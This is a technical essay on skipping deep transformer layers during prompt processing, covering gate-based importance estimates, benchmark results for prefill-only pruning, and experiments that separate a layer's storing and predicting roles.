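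Across the nine layers, the number of missing layer updates rises from one in the input used for layer 24 to nine in the input used for layer 32. The total is 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 per token. Skipping 20 layers instead of ten would raise it to 190, so the damage can grow much faster than the number of skipped layers. This count is only a rough guide to the damage, because some updates matter far more than others.

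The last prompt token still runs through all 32 layers, but its result is not exact. In layer 24 it attends to approximate keys and values for the first time, so its hidden state is slightly wrong from there on, and so are the keys and values it stores from layer 25 upwards. *RidgeFill* (Johnston and Smith, 2026) notes the same effect for its method, which runs a longer stretch of recent tokens through every layer.

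They also show that there are several ways to treat the skipped part of the cache. The experimenter can leave it empty, so that the deep layers have no record of those tokens. The experimenter can reuse the hidden state from the split layer unchanged, as He and colleagues do. Or a linear map, fitted beforehand on sample text, can estimate what would have entered each layer:

x̂ = A x + b

Here x is the hidden state at the split layer, x̂ is the estimated input to a deeper layer, and each deeper layer has its own matrix A and vector b. A poor score after skipping layers may mean that reading the prompt requires those layers, or only that the estimated inputs were too crude.

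In principle the filling could be perfect because, as Ma and colleagues point out, the hidden states at the split layer determine everything the deeper layers will store. Those layers have no other input. But a perfect filling might require repeating all the computation of the skipped layers. An experiment can measure how much of that computation the keys and values require.

### Why training does not separate the two jobs

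Models compute deep predictions for prompt tokens, even if most of them are useless, because training text has no division into prompt and reply. *PyramidInfer* (2024) notes that during training the model predicts the next token at every input token, so each token's keys and values can carry information about the next token as well as context for later ones. A trained model uses the same weights on a prompt, so it still makes these predictions.

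Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make the two jobs visible in the gradient, the signal that tells training how to adjust the weights:

∇loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇θᵢ lossⱼ

θᵢ stands for the weights as used at position i, and lossⱼ is the error of the prediction at position j. Terms with j = i improve a token's own prediction. Terms with j > i improve later predictions by changing what the token leaves behind. For the last layer's feed-forward step, all terms with j > i are zero, because its output reaches no later token. Training shapes that step for prediction alone, while lower layers get both signals.

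The second signal can matter a lot. Wu and colleagues built an artificial task in which the correct output was sometimes the current number and sometimes a sum of sines computed from the previous ten numbers. A two-layer model does well if it computes each sine early and stores it for later. In one version of the task, a normally trained model had an error of 0.016, while one trained without the j > i terms had an error of 0.97, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

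In small language models, leaving out these terms did much less harm. Wu and colleagues conclude that such models mostly compute features for predicting the next token, and that the same features happen to be useful to later tokens. Storing information specifically for later tokens became more important in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The study compared whole models, so it does not show at what depth the useful features arise. But if predicting and storing largely share features, a layer that seems to serve only prediction may also be improving what later tokens read.

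### Timing, token and function

Discussions of these experiments often conflate three distinctions: whether the model processes a token during prefill or decode, whether the token came from the prompt or was generated, and whether a layer's output is used to store that token or to predict the next one. These distinctions coincide for an ordinary prompt token but not in other cases.

| Token | Timing | Origin | What the model uses |
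|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt token before the last | prefill | prompt | its keys and values |
| Last prompt token | prefill | prompt | its prediction, then its keys and values |
| Newest generated token | decode | reply | its prediction, then its keys and values |
| Older generated token | decode, already finished | reply | its keys and values |
| Answer option under test, all but its final token | usually prefill | experimenter | its prediction, and its keys and values |
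| First reply, during the second turn | decode or prefill | earlier reply | its keys and values |

When He and colleagues let the last prompt token skip the deep layers of Qwen3-VL-8B along with the rest of the prompt, accuracy on written math problems fell from 80.21% to 77.33%. The score on HotpotQA, which asks questions about several documents, fell from 63.13% to 11.45%. HotpotQA probably suffered more because its answers are short, so a wrong first token can ruin the whole answer, while a worked math solution can begin in many ways. Changing the last prompt token's hidden state can also affect later predictions, but only if it changes the first word the model writes or, as *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, alters a key or value that later steps read.

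The model uses each generated token to predict the next one only once. After it has used "Paris" to predict the full stop, it never uses that token's final hidden state again and keeps only its keys and values. From then on, it uses "Paris" in the same way as a word in the prompt. If deep layers are not needed for storing tokens, the model should also still work well with approximate deep keys and values for words it has already generated. Removing the deep layers from generated tokens altogether cannot test this, because it also removes them from the prediction.

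Likelihood-scored tests complicate matters further. The simplest score for an answer option, which EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* gives in its general form, adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. If "Around 1427" consists of the tokens "Around", "14" and "27", the score is:

log P("Around" | question) + log P("14" | question, "Around") + log P("27" | question, "Around", "14")

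The model computes the three probabilities from its outputs at the last prompt token, at "Around" and at "14". The deep layers' output at "27" is not used. Because the model can process the question and the option in one pass, the whole test takes place during prefill, even though it depends on predictions. Skipping the deep layers for every token in that pass tests shallow prediction. To test whether a full-depth model can work with an approximate record of the question, an experimenter can run the last prompt token and the option through every layer and skip the deep layers only for the earlier prompt tokens. If the options are single letters, the model predicts only from the last prompt token.

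If a pruning rule skips layers only during prefill, the answer to a second user turn may depend on whether the server kept its cache from the first turn, even when the text and the rule are the same. If the server kept the cache, the model's first reply still has the keys and values that all the layers computed. Otherwise, the server has to process the conversation again, and the rule now applies to that reply too.

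### Four conditions

To find out which stage needs the deep layers, an experimenter should test the same model on the same tasks in four conditions: no pruning, pruning for the prompt only, pruning for the reply only, and pruning for both. The last prompt token should count as part of the reply, since the model predicts the first reply token from that position.

Suppose the intact model solves 80% of a set of math problems. If it solves 78% with prompt-only pruning, 5% with reply-only pruning and 4% with both, the pruned layers were needed for writing the reply. If the scores are 10%, 75% and 5%, they were needed for reading the prompt. If the model solves 75% with either cut alone but 5% with both, the intact stage can make up for the pruned one, and the scores from the separate cuts would not have predicted the combined score. Uniform pruning gives only the intact score and the score with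 both stages pruned.

Comparing prompt-only pruning with no pruning shows how much approximate keys and values for the prompt hurt performance. The reply-only condition is harder to interpret because it removes three things at once: the deep layers' contribution to predicting the next token, the keys and values those layers would store for generated tokens, and generated tokens' access to the prompt's keys and values in those layers.

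If the removed layers reach the top of the stack, pruning for the reply only and pruning for both the prompt and the reply must produce identical output under the same decoding procedure. No reply token enters the removed layers, so their processing of the prompt cannot affect the reply. The two conditions can differ only if at least one layer above the removed ones remains, as when Gromov and colleagues removed deep layers but kept the last one.

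*PDTrim* (2025), a method for servers that run prefill and decode on separate machines, tests two of the four conditions. It compares removing a block of layers from decode alone and removing it from both stages, and keeps the block in prefill if that clearly helps. This shows whether prefill needs the block once it has been removed from decode, but not whether prefill needs it when decode still has it, which is the case that matters for prefill-only pruning.

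Other experiments directly separate storing from predicting. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz let the current token run through all layers, but hold the hidden states of all earlier tokens, including those the model generated, fixed from a chosen layer upwards. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* describes an experiment that skips one layer for all tokens up to a chosen position. It measures the effect only on later tokens, so any effect must come from what the model stored for the earlier ones.

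Reply-only pruning may look worse than prompt-only pruning in free generation partly because, as Ma and colleagues note, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, whereas the prompt's tokens are given. Comparing next-token probabilities on a fixed text removes that difference.

### What the architecture leaves open

Because of the architecture, skipping the last layer for prompt tokens that don't need to predict the next token has no effect, whatever the prompt or task. A graph of how much each layer matters for these tokens therefore has to end at zero. This partly explains the low scores that He and colleagues report for the final layers. Only the scores for layers below the last can be evidence of how the model was trained.

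There is no such guarantee for layer 31 of 32. Its processing of the prompt can affect the reply only through the keys and values of layer 32, but that may be enough to have a large effect. For example, layer 31 might work out the name behind a description in the prompt, and layer 32 might copy that name into the reply. Skipping layer 31 for the prompt would then remove the name from the reply. Having few layers above makes a large effect less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

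The effect of approximating an entry also depends on how much attention the entry receives. Attention returns a weighted average of values, so an error of length 1 in a value shifts the result by 0.001 if the token's weight is 0.001, and by 0.9 if its weight is 0.9. Errors in keys are harder to bound this way because they change the weights. In a long prompt, the answer to a particular question may depend on a single entry, so the average loss could be small even when the model completely fails to retrieve a name or a number.

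*PDTrim* makes an architectural argument for the opposite conclusion. It argues that an error in prefill affects all the prompt's tokens at once, and every decode step then reads the damaged cache entries again, whereas an error in a single decode step affects only that token and those after it. Both effects are real. The model uses less of what the deep layers compute for a prompt token, but a prompt has many tokens and the model reads them repeatedly. Which effect is larger, and how far below the last layer the redundancy extends, depends on what trained models store in their keys and values.

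## Removing deep layers for the prompt only

Without any retraining, He et al. skipped the last third of a model's layers while it processed the prompt, then used every layer to generate the reply. Average scores fell by 1.72 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.84 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.12 for Gemma-3-12B. They developed this method, called prefill-only pruning (POP), after estimating how much each layer matters for processing the prompt and for generating the reply.

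### A gate on every layer

They define a layer's importance as the rise in the model's average loss when an experimenter removes that layer. Measuring this for each of Llama's 32 layers, in each of the two stages, would take 64 evaluations. He and colleagues estimate the scores from gradients instead. They multiply a layer's two updates by a number g, the gate:

y = x + g · Attn(x, K, V)

x′ = y + g · FFN(y)

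With g = 1 the layer works as usual, and with g = 0 it passes the hidden state through unchanged. The layer computes its own keys and values from x, so the gate does not affect them. The gate stays at 1 during the measurement. The gradient shows how much the loss changes with a tiny change in the gate, and a formula extrapolates from this to estimate the effect of setting g to 0. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) used gates in a similar way to prune image-recognition networks.

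The extrapolation is a second-order Taylor expansion around g = 1:

loss(0) − loss(1) ≈ −loss′(1) + ½ loss″(1)

Here loss′ is the slope of the loss as the gate changes, and loss″ is the rate at which that slope changes. (He and colleagues mistakenly print the slope term with a plus sign, but this doesn't affect the result because the term drops out.) Second derivatives take a lot of computation in a large model. To avoid them, He and colleagues take only the prompts from their calibration data, sample a reply to each one from the model, and compute the loss on that reply.

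Sampling helps for a simple reason. Let p(r) be the probability that the model gives to a reply r, which depends on the gate. The loss on r is −ln p(r), and its slope is −p′(r)/p(r). The average slope over replies drawn with probability p(r) is then:

Σ p(r) · (−p′(r)/p(r)) = −Σ p′(r) = 0

The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1 at every gate setting, so any increases and decreases must cancel. That removes the first-order term. The second derivative of the loss on r is (p′/p)² − p″/p. Its second part averages to zero for the same reason, which leaves the average of the squared slope:

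importance ≈ ½ × average of (loss′)²

He and colleagues drop the factor of ½, which does not change the ranking of the layers.

Suppose again that "The capital of France is" has two possible continuations, "Paris" with a probability of 0.9 and "a" with 0.1, and that the log-odds of "Paris" over "a" rise steadily by 1 as a layer's gate goes from 0 to 1. At g = 1, the log-probability of "Paris" then rises at a rate of 0.1 and that of "a" falls at a rate of 0.9. The average rate is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and the average square is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The estimated importance is half of that, 0.045 nats. Closing the gate would lower the probability of "Paris" to 0.77 and raise the loss by 0.059 nats. For a layer that raises the log-odds by 3, the estimate is 0.41 nats and the true figure is 0.77, so the approximation gets worse as a layer's influence grows.

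Neither simplification holds in general if the replies come from a dataset instead of the model. In *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning*, Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018) derived nearly the same score using real data, but their formula for the second derivative is exact only if the model's distribution matches the data's. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) show that squared gradients computed from training labels need not contain useful information about second derivatives, and argue that the conditions required for them to do so are unlikely to hold in practice.

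When the replies are sampled from the intact model, the expected rise in loss equals the KL divergence between the intact model and the gated one, summed over the reply. The score therefore estimates how much removing a layer would change the model's replies, but not whether it would make them worse.

### Two importance curves

To separate the stages, He and colleagues give every layer two gates. The prefill gate multiplies the layer's updates for all prompt tokens except the last, and the decode gate multiplies its updates for the last prompt token and every reply token. The loss covers only the reply tokens, so the prefill gate can affect it only through the keys and values that the prompt tokens produce in higher layers. One forward and one backward pass per sample give the slope of the loss with respect to every gate, and Llama-3.1-8B has 64 gates.

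The scores are for Llama-3.1-8B on WizardLM-V2-196K, a text dataset of instructions, and Qwen3-VL-8B on LLaVA-Instruct-150K, which pairs instructions with images. The curves look similar in both models. Decode importance is moderate in the first few layers and increases with depth, and in the final layers it is often too high to fit on the plot. Prefill importance is also moderate in the first layers, but it falls through the middle layers and is close to zero near the top. In most layers, the decode score is well above the prefill score.

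The architecture forces the prefill curve to end at zero, but the curve's decline through the middle layers and its low scores several layers below the top are properties of the trained models.

### The procedure

He and colleagues did not use the scores to select individual layers. They took from them the general lesson that deep layers matter least for the prompt, and then fixed the share to skip at one third after trying several values. That means 10 of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B and 12 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B. For a prompt of N tokens, Qwen3-VL-8B works as follows:

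1. The first N − 1 tokens pass through layers 1 to 24 in the ordinary way.
2. Each of layers 25 to 36 applies its own normalisation and its own key and value matrices to the hidden states that left layer 24, rotates the keys to mark each token's position, and stores the results. It skips its attention and feed-forward steps.
3. The last prompt token passes through all 36 layers and attends to the stored entries, exact and approximate. Its final hidden state predicts the first token of the reply.
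4. Each reply token passes through all 36 layers.

This procedure is exactly equivalent to setting the prefill gates of layers 25 to 36 to zero, which leaves the hidden state unchanged after layer 24 while each of those layers still computes keys and values from it. The extra matrix products in the second step take less than 5% of the computation of a full layer. The method saves no memory, because the model still uses the weights of every layer to write the reply.

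### Scores with the prompt read by two thirds of the layers

He et al. tested Llama-3.1-8B on eight text benchmarks, and the other two models on the same eight plus four with images. The model ranks given answers in MMLU and HellaSwag and writes its own in the other tests listed here. MultiFieldQA and HotpotQA ask questions about long documents, and TextVQA asks about text in photographs. Each cell gives the intact model's score, then the score with POP, in percent.

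| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.33 → 67.43 | 74.95 → 75.05 | 71.46 → 71.37 |
| HellaSwag | 79.50 → 78.29 | 76.60 → 76.44 | 81.96 → 81.96 |
| GSM8K | 79.68 → 77.26 | 81.50 → 80.21 | 73.62 → 73.16 |
| HumanEval | 68.29 → 64.63 | 92.07 → 89.63 | 82.32 → 81.10 |
| MultiFieldQA | 54.57 → 52.88 | 53.53 → 52.34 | 55.90 → 57.33 |
| HotpotQA | 55.66 → 53.48 | 65.49 → 63.13 | 59.62 → 59.11 |
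| TextVQA | not tested | 82.24 → 80.73 | 67.02 → 63.71 |
| Average of all tests | 70.19 → 68.47 | 74.00 → 73.16 | 63.07 → 62.95 |

Uniform pruning of a quarter of the layers with ShortGPT left Llama-3.1-8B with 0.38% on GSM8K and 0% on HumanEval. With POP, the model keeps 97% of its original GSM8K score and 94.6% of its HumanEval score. (The paper's text gives 95.64% for HumanEval, which does not match its own table.) Wanda, which sets 30% of individual weights to zero and keeps every layer, gives similar averages of 68.53, 73.16 and 62.55, but did not make the models faster on the A100 chips that He and colleagues used.

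The losses are small, but Llama-3.1-8B scores lower on all eight tests. It loses about 1.0 point on average on tests where it ranks given answers and 2.5 on tests where it writes its own. Qwen3-VL-8B loses nothing on average on the ranking tests and 1.3 points on the writing tests. Any single drop in the table is weak evidence, since Llama's 3.66-point drop on HumanEval, for example, amounts to only six of 164 problems. Still, the pattern across tests suggests that processing the prompt without the deep layers slightly harms the reply.

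A re-test by Johnston and Smith found more harm on long inputs. They ran POP with its published settings on eight tasks from LongBench, which also contains MultiFieldQA and HotpotQA, using 50 samples per task. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 42.8 with POP and 49.7 intact. They also measured the loss on the last 512 tokens of long documents, excluding tokens that the model could have copied as part of a repeated phrase. POP raised this loss by 0.373 nats for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.044 for Qwen3-8B and 0.016 for Qwen3.5-9B. The increase for Llama is substantial, since it multiplies perplexity by 1.45, while the increases for the Qwen models are small.

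Much of Llama's loss appears to come from the crude way of filling the cache. Johnston and Smith compared two methods while skipping the last 12 of the 32 layers for all but the final 4,096 prompt tokens. Reusing the split layer's hidden state raised the loss by 0.406 nats, while estimating the deeper layers' inputs with fitted linear maps raised it by only 0.030 nats. By this measure, running the deep layers on the prompt adds little beyond what a linear map can recover from layer 20.

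### Skipping more layers

He and colleagues varied the share of skipped layers in Qwen3-VL-8B from 20% to 60%. They measured the speed-up of prefill with 1,024-token prompts in batches of four. Johnston and Smith give a formula for the best possible speed-up, on the assumption that every layer costs the same and that filling the cache is free:

maximum speed-up = 1 / ( S/L + (1 − S/L) × T/N )

S is the number of layers that every token passes through, L is the total number of layers, N is the number of prompt tokens, and T is the number of prompt tokens that also pass through the remaining L − S layers. In POP, T is 1, so for a long prompt the limit is approximately L/S. The last column applies the formula to each nominal share.

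| Layers skipped for the prompt | GSM8K | HotpotQA | Measured speed-up | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 81.50 | 65.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 83.09 | 65.46 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| 25% | 82.34 | 65.81 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 33% | 80.21 | 63.13 | 1.37 | 1.50 |
| 40% | 80.82 | 61.69 | 1.46 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 78.54 | 34.69 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 38.51 | 5.45 | 1.96 | 2.50 |

With half the layers skipped for the prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B keeps 96% of its GSM8K score but only 53% of its HotpotQA score. The model writes its answers to both tests with all its layers, so the difference must come from what each task needs from the prompt. A GSM8K problem is a few sentences long, and a worked solution usually restates its numbers. Once the model has written "48 clips in April", later tokens can attend to that phrase, which has exact keys and values at every depth. In HotpotQA, the model has to find facts in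 several documents and answer in a few words, which are too few to make up for the skipped layers in this way.

He and colleagues suggest that the slight gains at 20% and 25% come from filtering out noise in the deep layers. Chance is a simpler explanation. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about one point, and the HotpotQA scores barely change.

As more layers are skipped, the measured speed-up falls from 95% of the maximum at the smallest cut to 78% at the largest. Filling the cache explains part of this. If filling the cache for a skipped layer takes 5% as long as running it, the maximum speed-up with 60% of layers skipped is 2.33 instead of 2.50. The last prompt token also needs its own pass through the whole model, which requires the chip to fetch every weight again. This reduces the speed-up most when prompts are short. With 32-token prompts in batches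 of eight, Gemma-3-12B ran only 1.02 times as fast, compared with 1.37 times at 2,048 tokens. With image inputs, Qwen3-VL-8B had a speed-up of 1.16 to 1.19, probably because part of the waiting time is spent in the separate network that encodes the image.

POP can also be combined with other methods that save prefill time. FlexPrefill, which skips less important parts of the attention computation, made Llama-3.1-8B 1.13 times as fast on inputs of 32,000 tokens, with a HotpotQA score of 56.39 against 57.83 for the full model. Adding POP raised the speed-up to 1.54 times and lowered the score to 54.34. A more aggressive FlexPrefill setting without POP gave a speed-up of only 1.22 times and a score of 47.79.

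### Skipping other layers and omitting the cache

When He and colleagues skipped the first third of Qwen3-VL-8B's layers for the prompt instead of the last third, the model's score fell to 0.15% on GSM8K and to zero on HotpotQA. Skipping every third layer gave 56.48% on GSM8K and 6.81% on HotpotQA. All these variants skip a third of the layers, so it matters a great deal which layers are skipped.

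The position of the skipped layers also determines how many stored keys and values change, so the comparison does not show that shallow layers are intrinsically more important. Skipping layers 25 to 36 leaves the keys and values exact up to layer 25 and alters them in the 11 layers above. Skipping layers 1 to 12 alters them in 35 of the 36 layers, and layer 13 receives the words' starting vectors directly. Skipping early layers would therefore do more damage even if every layer contributed equally. Skipping a middle block would have helped to separate the effect of position from the importance of the layers, but He and colleagues report no such run.

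Leaving the skipped layers' part of the cache empty reduced the GSM8K score to 2.05% and the HotpotQA score to 1.18%. During the reply, the deep layers therefore need some record of the prompt, even though they can work with a poor one. The scores probably fell both because the deep layers look up information in the prompt during the reply and because the empty cache disrupts attention itself. Attention weights always sum to one, so without the prompt's entries all the weight falls on the last prompt token and the few tokens written so far, which hardly ever happens in training.

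When the last prompt token also skipped the deep layers, the HotpotQA score fell from 63.13% to 11.45%, as the previous section described. With POP's other settings unchanged, processing perhaps thousands of earlier tokens at reduced depth lowers the score by 2.36 points, and adding this single token, which has to make the prediction, lowers it by another 51.68. This is the clearest evidence among the paper's benchmark results that the deep layers serve prediction more than storage.

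### Wrong values, similar attention outputs

He and colleagues measured how much skipping layers changes the entries that the deep layers store. They ran the intact and pruned versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on WizardLM text and compared them in layers 25 to 36 by cosine similarity. The similarity of the hidden states fell gradually from 1.0 at the split to 0.71, and that of the stored values fell to as low as 0.46. However, the similarity of the attention outputs during decode stayed above 0.96 in all twelve layers. He and colleagues conclude that attention acts as a stabiliser, since a weighted average over many tokens smooths out the errors in individual ones.

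Averaging can produce these figures even when information is lost. Suppose that each value vector consists of a part shared by all tokens and a part specific to its token, and that POP's filling preserves the shared part but replaces the specific part with an unrelated vector of the same length. If the true and filled values have a cosine similarity of 0.46, the shared part accounts for 46% of the squared length. When attention averages 30 such values with equal weights, the specific parts largely cancel in both versions, and the two averages have a similarity of 0.96 even though the token-specific part of every filled value is wrong.

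Removing deep layers for the prompt only does little harm when the reply needs just the prompt's general topic. It matters when attention has to pick out one token and copy its content, because the error is then not averaged out over many tokens. When Johnston and Smith hid short facts in long texts, POP lowered Llama-3.1-8B's retrieval score from 99.8 to 94.1.

Attention to exact entries also raises the similarity. A reply token attends to the prompt and to earlier reply tokens, which have passed through every layer. If 90% of the attention weight goes to exact entries, the output can have a similarity of 0.99 to the original even when the other 10% goes to values in entirely wrong directions. The drift analysis does not include the share of weight that went to the prompt.

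### From one gate to ten missing layers

He and colleagues argue that the gate scores already account for this drift, because if skipping a layer badly distorted the layers above it, its gate would have a large gradient and a high score. This is true of a small change to one layer, but POP makes a large change to ten or more layers at once, and the scores are a poor guide to the effect of that for two reasons.

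The estimate uses only the slope at g = 1, where the layer is fully active. A model might tolerate a 1% reduction in a layer's updates and fail when they disappear. The effects of several layers can also add up or cancel. If one gate controlled all ten skipped layers of Llama-3.1-8B, its slope would be the sum of the ten individual slopes, and its score would be the average square of that sum:

joint score = average of (loss′₁ + loss′₂ + … + loss′₁₀)²

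Suppose ten layers each have a slope of 0.1 or −0.1 on every sample. Each layer then scores 0.01, and the ten scores add up to 0.1. If the slopes are unrelated, the joint score is also 0.1. If they always have the same sign, it is 1.0, ten times as much. If five of them always have the opposite sign to the other five, it is zero. He and colleagues report only the single-layer scores, though they could have computed the joint score from the gradients they already had.

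Earlier pruning methods that relied on similar scores removed parts gradually. Molchanov and colleagues observed that a filter's contribution changes as pruning goes on, and usually removed about 2% of the filters before re-estimating the scores. Theis and colleagues removed one feature map at a time. *TraceNAS* (2026) criticises another pruning method for scoring layers individually, because this misses the joint effect of removing several. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* gives an example from uniform pruning.

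This 2026 paper found that removing deep layers progressively destroys the path to the output, so the advantage of removing middle layers instead increases as more layers are removed.

The benchmarks make up for this weakness in the case of the prompt, because POP removes ten or more layers together and the models still work. The gates were used to choose which layers to cut, but the measured result of cutting them doesn't depend on the gates' accuracy. There is no such check for the reply, so the claim that importance rises steadily with depth is supported only by the single-layer estimates.

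### How prompt and reply lengths affect the gap

The distance between the two curves also depends on the calibration data. Both scores add up contributions from every reply token, so both grow with the length of the reply. Their ratio depends on how much the reply tokens attend to the prompt, because the prefill gate affects a prediction only through that attention, while the decode gate directly affects the hidden state of the token that makes the prediction.

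If attention were spread evenly over all earlier tokens, a 50-token prompt would receive 83% of the weight when there are ten reply tokens, but only 9% when there are 500. Long replies to short instructions would therefore lower the prefill score per token, and short answers to long documents would raise it. He and colleagues do not report the lengths of their calibration prompts or of the model's sampled replies. The gap might be narrower if the same gates were applied to prompts like those in HotpotQA.

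Length is less likely to explain the shapes of the curves, because it affects all layers of a model, whereas prefill importance falls with depth and decode importance rises. But tasks that depend on details in the prompt could raise the prefill scores of particular deep layers, and an average over general instructions would not show this.

### Where the answer begins on a ranking test

POP's results on likelihood-scored tests depend on which tokens count as the prompt, and He and colleagues do not describe how they decided this. They ran these tests with lm-evaluation-harness, a standard library that splits each request into a context and a continuation. If their program ignored this split and treated every input token except the last as part of the prompt, most of a candidate answer would also skip the deep layers, and the test would mostly measure how well the model predicts answers without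 those layers.

Presumably POP skipped the deep layers only for the context, and the candidate answers passed through all the layers. HellaSwag's candidate endings are several words long, so if they had been pruned too, the model would have had to predict most of each ending from the hidden state at layer 24. The scores make that unlikely, because Qwen3-VL-8B lost only 0.16 points on the test with POP, but 28 points when ShortGPT removed a quarter of its layers for every token.

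In that case, HellaSwag is an easy test of prompt-only pruning. The words that distinguish one ending from another are in the continuation, which the model processes at full depth. The shortened stack processes only a short description of a scene. MMLU is more informative if, as is usual, the prompt contains the question and all four options and the model predicts only a letter. The shortened stack then processes everything that distinguishes the options, and the three models still lose at most 0.90 points.

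### The missing reply-only condition

He and colleagues compare POP with the intact model and with uniform pruning, but they don't test a model that reads the prompt at full depth and writes the reply with fewer layers. Their uniform baseline, ShortGPT, also removes different layers from POP. It selects a quarter of the layers by cosine similarity, while POP skips the last third. The gap between 0.38% and 77.26% on GSM8K therefore reflects both which layers are removed and whether layers are also removed for the reply.

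The block of layers that POP skips includes the last layer, so reply-only and uniform pruning give the same replies, and one more run would have settled both points. That run would almost certainly have failed, since Gromov and colleagues removed the deepest layers except the last and their models still failed quickly without healing.

Such a failure would still be hard to interpret. The matrix that turns hidden states into token scores works with the output of the last layer, and a hidden state from layer 24 may contain the right prediction in a form that this matrix cannot use. The final layers' high decode scores could partly reflect their role in converting hidden states into a usable form. Removing a block that ends below the last layer, such as layers 21 to 30 of Llama's 32, would leave this conversion in place, and all four conditions could then give different results. That comparison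 matters because *PDTrim* reaches the opposite conclusion about which stage is more fragile.

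## Measuring storing and predicting separately

Two experiments from 2026 vary the depth of both stages, including the reply-only condition that POP's tests lacked. Ma and colleagues at NVIDIA used five production hybrids of 30 to 320 billion parameters. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, used much smaller models that apply the same layers several times, so the number of passes can differ between prompt and reply.

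### What a recurrent layer stores

The fixed-size memory of a recurrent layer is a set of matrices, which every token updates. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, each recurrent layer has 48 of them, with 128 rows and 128 columns each. For each token and matrix S, the layer computes a key k, a value v, a write strength β and a decay g, the last two between 0 and 1:

new S = g (S − β k kᵀS) + β k vᵀ

The decay fades older content, the subtraction removes part of what S already held under the key k, and the last term writes the new value v there. To read from S, the model computes Sᵀq, where q is the current token's query. If β were 1, a query equal to k would return exactly v right after the update.

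As in attention, everything the layer stores about a token comes from the hidden state that enters the layer. But in attention, later tokens can give a bad entry little weight, while a bad write to S stays mixed with everything else in the matrix until it decays. Hybrids are therefore a harder test of shallow prompt reading than attention-only models.

### One layer at a time

Ma and colleagues took 48 passages of web text and split each into a prompt of about 3,500 tokens and a continuation of 256. In one run, they removed a single layer's output for the prompt tokens only. The layer still stored its own keys, values or matrix updates, so the removal could affect the continuation only through what higher layers stored. In the other run, they processed the prompt normally and removed the layer's output for the continuation tokens only. In both runs, they measured the KL divergence from the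 intact model's next-token probabilities. The continuation was fixed text, so the altered model's mistakes never became part of its later input.

The table shows how many of the tested layers were more harmful to remove for the continuation than for the prompt. The last column gives the ratio of the two harms in the deep layers, which the later experiments skip.

| Model | Continuation cost higher | Ratio in deep layers |
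|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 16 of 16 layers | 5.6 to 49 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 16 of 17 | 5.5 to 38 |
| Kimi-Linear | 23 of 26 | 5.4 to 96 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super | 18 of 22 | 6.5 to 14 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 7 of 7 from layer 24 of 45 upwards | 11 to 19 |

In the first four models, all the exceptions are in the first quarter of the layers. In GLM-5.3-Flash, the prompt is more sensitive than the continuation in the layers below layer 24. The result also holds outside hybrid models. In Qwen3-8B-Base, which uses only attention, removing a layer raised the loss more for the continuation than for the prompt in 34 of the 35 layers below the last.

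Near the top of the stack, removing layers for the prompt does less and less damage, while removing them for the continuation does more damage again. POP's importance curves have a similar shape, but He and colleagues estimated those from gradients, whereas these results come from removing the layers.

Removing the layer for the prompt does less harm than removing it for the continuation, even though it affects about 14 times as many tokens. But web text is an easy test of prompt reading, because the next word often depends mainly on the last few words, which are no longer in the prompt after the first part of the continuation. Ma and colleagues don't report a run with the layer removed for both the prompt and the continuation, so the test doesn't show whether the two effects are additive.

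### Skipping all the deep layers

For the larger cut, Ma and colleagues ran all prompt tokens except the last through only the first 63% to 89% of the layers. They otherwise followed POP, but the skipped recurrent layers also updated their matrices from the split layer's hidden state. Without training, this changed the next-token probabilities by 0.03 to 0.09 nats per token.

They compared this with an untrained early exit at the same depth, which sends the split layer's hidden state straight to the output matrix, so no deep layer contributes to the prediction. The early exit changed the probabilities by 6.8 to 11.1 nats per token, at least 70 times as much.

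The figure for the prompt is low partly because of how they chose the split. They took the shallowest split where the first skipped layer was an attention layer, the loss rose by no more than 0.075 nats per token, and the model passed a copying test. Nemotron-3.5-Super has only eight attention layers. A split at layer 69 raised its loss by 0.091 nats, just over the limit, and the next candidate was layer 78, which is why the model's split is so deep.

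| Model | Layers | Chosen split | Rise in loss | A shallower split | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 48 | 31 (65%) | 0.074 | 23 (48%) | 0.102 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 52 | 33 (63%) | 0.075 | 19 (37%) | 0.182 |
| Kimi-Linear | 27 | 19 (70%) | 0.031 | 11 (41%) | 0.174 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 45 | 31 (69%) | 0.035 | 19 (42%) | 0.172 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super | 88 | 78 (89%) | 0.065 | 58 (66%) | 0.216 |

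However, the contrast with the early exit doesn't depend on the rule. Even at the shallower splits in the table, the loss rises by only 0.10 to 0.22 nats.

### Is the early exit a fair comparison?

The output matrix was trained on hidden states from the last layer, not from layer 31 of 48. As with reply-only pruning, an early exit may therefore fail simply because the matrix cannot use the hidden states it receives.

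A rough calculation suggests that this problem is severe. Suppose a model gave each of 100,000 tokens the same probability. Its divergence from the original model would be ln(100,000), or 11.5 nats, minus the original's uncertainty. If that uncertainty is about 1.8 nats, close to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's loss on web text, the divergence is 9.7 nats. The early exits' divergences are in the same range, so they predict little better than uniform guessing. A hidden state two thirds of the way up the stack surely contains more information than that.

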